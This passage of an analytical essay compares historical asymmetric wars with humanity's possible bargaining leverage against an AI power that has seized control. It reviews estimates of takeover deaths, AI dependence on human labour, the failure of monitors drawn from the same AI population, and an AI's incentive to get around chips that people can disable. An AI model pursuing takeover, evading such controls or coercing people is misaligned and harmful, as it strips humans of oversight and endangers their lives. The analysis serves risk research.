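| Stronger side has a limited stake | India in Sri Lanka | The AI loses little by leaving people alone |
| Weaker side survives and keeps imposing costs | The FLN in Algeria | The AI needs human labour |
| Stronger side is divided at home | France over Algeria | Copies or rival systems disagree |
| Outside powers press for a settlement | The United States in 1976 | Other AI systems need people |
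| Stronger side limits its use of force | Britain off Iceland | Law, binding commitments or fear of failure |

These counterparts are only analogies, since refusing to wire a data centre differs from fighting a guerrilla war, and losing a computer differs from losing a soldier. How well they hold also depends on the AI's power. An AI that still needs people to build and repair its machines is much more vulnerable than one that can maintain itself and defeat any human attack.

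### Whether an AI power would care less

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI systems that had already seized effectively all power would give up almost nothing by letting people live. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

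An AI wholly indifferent to people would still have no reason to give up even this much. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, notes that less than a billionth of the sun's light falls on the Earth. He compares this to $77.18 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, the same fraction, which Arnault will not give away just because someone asks. The bargaining models support the same conclusion.

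Greenblatt agrees that AI systems with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of building, but thinks they would probably have some slight motive. Greenblatt puts the chance that they would have such a motive and that it would be enough to keep people alive at about 70 percent. Allowing for other causes of death, including the takeover itself, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would cause extinction about 25 percent of the time and kill half of all people on average. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could take over the world and would be inclined to, but they disagree more about whether extinction would follow.

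The figure of a billionth also depends on the AI being patient. If an AI valued each month 1 percent less than the month before, it would lose 1 percent of the value of everything by waiting a month, which is ten million times the original figure. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal. An AI could also lose more by sparing people if several AIs were racing to expand and none could risk falling behind.

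*The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes that an AI's stake in a conflict with humans would be small. It argues that more resources help with almost any goal, and that these resources include the air, water and sunlight people need to live. It also argues that people would be a threat because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals, and that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals would probably use it.

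Building a rival AI may be the worst harm people could do to an AI power, and so their best source of leverage, but the risk that they would do it would also be the AI's strongest reason to subdue them. France, by contrast, could leave Algeria without worrying that the FLN would then create something stronger than France.

*A critique of MIRI's The Problem* argues that an AI could contain a threat without eliminating it, just as people develop vaccines rather than kill everything that carries disease, and fence off large animals rather than exterminate them. This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would have to kill everyone, but a fenced animal has no leverage over the people who fenced it in. An AI might care very little whether people lived, as long as they could no longer make advanced chips. People might then survive easily but lose the means to bargain for anything else.

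### How far AI systems still need people

In late 2026 AI systems still depend on many people. Data centres need so many electricians and other skilled workers that homebuilders are running short of them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that where data centre construction is booming, pay for skilled trades is growing faster than in homebuilding. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, find that the shortage is raising costs for homes and businesses. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reports that it could also slow the construction of data centres.

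AI systems depend on people to mine the materials, make the chips and keep the power stations running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI that killed these workers would destroy the system that kept it running, and it could not be confident of replacing them unless it had first tested whether it could do all of their work.

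For now, people could do an AI power enormous harm by refusing to work. But this leverage would not necessarily protect anyone except the workers. If an AI power needed ten million workers, they would be about one in 830 of the people alive, and it could treat them well and neglect the rest. Withholding labour also becomes harder to organise as the AI power needs fewer workers. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few whom it coerces or who willingly defect might be enough.

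Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves after every human had died. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI systems might become self-sufficient within five years and were more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years, expects it in about 50 years, and thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

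They disagree mainly about robots. Lee doubts that robot hands are close to matching human ones, which can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He also thinks that a robot that had to go back to the factory every week would not be worth using, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra suspects that the robots' software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots far more useful.

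Factories would still have to build enough robots. Lee has in mind between 100 million and a billion. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach a total of 100 million in the fourteenth year, assuming none broke. If they tripled output instead, they would get there in the tenth. Lee expects years of development before such growth can begin.

He also expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, so a mine in Chile, for example, would still need people on site to do what the machines can't. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could learn such tasks, and that very capable AI systems might bypass them by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Neither forecast rests on much data, since nobody seems to have mapped how many people each stage of AI production needs. Cotra would like someone to do this and track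 how the number changes.

The ability to do harm can endanger people as well as protect them. Greenblatt expects that a less powerful AI would kill a larger share of people in a takeover, because it would have more trouble securing victory without killing them. People might therefore be in the most danger of a violent takeover while they still had considerable leverage.

### Whether anything could replace a war-weary public

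In Mack's account, the people who bear the burden of a small war eventually force their government to stop. They can do this only if they value the war less than their leaders do and have some power over those leaders. An AI power made up of copies of one system might not meet either condition. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, imagines up to five companies, each running one to three leading AIs in a million copies. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same end, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book.

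It is also unclear what would replace casualties. A soldier's death can turn a family against a war because nothing will bring the soldier back. If an attack destroyed the computers running a thousand copies of an AI, the AI could start another thousand elsewhere, having lost chips, electricity and perhaps some time. Copies that shared its goal would object only if the war were no longer worth these losses, and an AI with no internal divisions would make the same calculation. Heavy enough losses might still make it stop, as in Fearon's model, but people would have to inflict all of the harm themselves, because there would be no domestic opposition to add to it.

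Copies of an AI could come to disagree if they learned different things or worked for different owners. The closest historical parallel would be the Portuguese dictatorship, whose elite split over its African wars. But Portugal's technocrats had careers and interests of their own, and nobody knows whether the copies would develop anything similar.

Rival systems with different goals are a more promising source of opposition, since one might refuse to support another's war. But according to the blog Bayesian Investor, AIs might provide checks and balances for one another and still treat people the way an unchecked government would if it had little need for them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may be able to settle their differences in ways that people cannot join, such as inspecting each other's minds for honesty or jointly building a successor that both trust.

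AI systems that cared about people might not be able to restrain selfish ones for long. In the earlier example based on Mohseni's model, the caring systems survived because monitors caught half of the selfish ones. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer selfish systems as selfishness spreads among them. Once more than a third of all systems are selfish, the penalties in that example become too small to stop the selfish systems from taking over the population. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

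Humans are the public most likely to grow weary of an AI power's war. As long as the AI operates through companies, it needs customers, employees and investors, and a conflict would disrupt their lives too. They could demand that the AI stop fighting, much as French voters did with their government, but they would lose influence as the AI became less dependent on them.

### Other AI systems as outside powers

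The United States pressed Britain to settle with Iceland in 1976 partly because it wanted to keep its base at Keflavík. One AI power might restrain another for a similar reason if it needed something from people. Mohseni finds that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share of resources, but only up to what human help is worth to an AI. Once AIs no longer needed that help, they would have no reason to compete for it.

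Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks it is broadly wrong to say that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing people want that people couldn't just take. This explanation is a common reply to the idea of trading with AI. The comparison is certainly weak in one respect, because people can't explain a job to an ant but already communicate easily with AI systems.

Some economists also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. MIRI answers that the principle fails once the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. Mohseni objects more narrowly that even if people always have something to sell, it has to be worth at least as much to the AI as the resources they need to live on. Mohseni's biological example of a useful partner becoming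 dispensable is the mitochondrion, which supplies energy in most complex cells. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would defend human property even if the AIs respected each other's property. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not become known as a thief among other farmers. In the same way, one AI could take what people own without making other AIs worry about their own possessions.

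A rival AI might also help people just to weaken a competitor. Such help can be valuable, but people could count on it only while the rivalry lasted. The Tamil Tigers are a discouraging precedent, since the Sri Lankan government armed them against India and later destroyed them.

An outside power that cared about people for their own sake would have a reason to help them even if it did not need them. Greenblatt suggests that aliens whom an AI met much later might reward it for having kept people alive, and since sparing them takes so few resources, a tiny reward might be enough. People could hardly use this in a negotiation, because they would have no way to find out whether such aliens exist.

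### What would restrain an AI power

Britain could have sunk Iceland's patrol ships but did not want the condemnation that would have followed. An AI power with no goodwill towards people would need another reason to hold back.

Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson puts his hope in a law that both people and AIs would accept. People could then live on income from their property even if nobody wanted their labour. Mohseni asks who would enforce this law once people no longer could. If another AI enforced it, the outcome would depend on whether that AI cared about people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. They expect that the human residents would end up with almost all the power despite these laws.

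In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties. A penalty that seems large now may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and a country's intentions may change once domination becomes possible. Both difficulties would arise with an AI power, although its intentions might change through further training or the design of its successor rather than through an election.

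Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which the other side is unsure whether domination is possible or whether anyone intends it. Modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. This could also apply early in a dispute with an AI, when people fear it but are not certain it means them harm.

Patell and Guest also discuss steps that would make domination very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their advantage is that they don't rely on anyone's good intentions. One such step might be to run an AI only on chips that people could disable and the AI could not replace. People would have to arrange this while they still controlled the chips, and the AI would have strong reason to look for a way around it.

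Self-interest could restrain an AI for a while without any of these measures. It might not be sure of winning, and Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies during a transitional period. Both reasons for restraint would weaken as the AI became stronger.

### Gradual gains and a decisive lead

An AI that gained power slowly might never confront people with a dispute in which everything was at stake. Suppose people would lose 100 units of value if it took full control, and it does so in twenty steps that each take 5 units. If people stopped it at any step, they would lose 8 units because they would no longer have the services it provides. Giving way looks like the smaller loss at every step, but after twenty steps people have lost all 100 units.

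Iceland extended its fishing limit in much this way. With AI, people would be in Britain's position, though with far more to lose. Those stakes would help them only if they treated an early step as the start of a series, as Britain did when it worried about precedents. Delay would also make stopping more expensive. MIRI expects AI to become more entangled with the economy, so the 8 in the example might rise to 20 or 30.

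People's remaining leverage could be hard to judge. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody is sure whether AI could replace the few remaining human workers. She also thinks AIs could control the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, in which case people might be unable to withhold their labour. Still, the historical conditions have the best chance of holding in this period, because an AI that needs people can lose something by fighting them.

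Almost none of the conditions would hold against an AI that no longer needed people and could defeat them easily. MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, though MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down. Yudkowsky and Soares compare war with such an AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, according to Lawfare's review of their book. If they are right, high stakes would make people fight harder without changing the outcome, and human survival would depend on what the AI valued or on limits people had imposed on it earlier.

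Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back rather than let industrial growth kill them. Levin therefore expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction, and thinks an outcome in between is less likely than Greenblatt does. If so, resistance might deter an AI that was unsure of winning, but it could also give a confident one a reason to kill people it would otherwise have ignored.

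### People without a single government

Humanity has no government that could accept or refuse an offer on its behalf, as Iceland's could, and people would disagree about whether to resist. Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, has asked why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that when an interviewer asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Far more people might cooperate with an AI power for money or safety, as thousands of Boers did with the British.

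An AI power could also offer different terms to different countries. Suppose ten countries make a part that it needs, but supplies from any two are enough. If all ten refused to sell, it would have to bargain with them together. But each has a reason to be one of the first two to accept, because the other eight may get nothing. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that controls what the AI depends on stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal, and needs this long before the AI reaches that point.

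Disunity has some advantages. The FLN outlasted France without the support of all Algerians, and an AI power could not end human resistance by capturing one capital or persuading one president to surrender. But disunity would also make it hard for people to offer peace. Iceland could not bind its next government to a deal, and humanity would have to bind thousands of groups that had never agreed to one. If any of them could secretly build a rival AI, the AI power would have little reason to make concessions to the rest.
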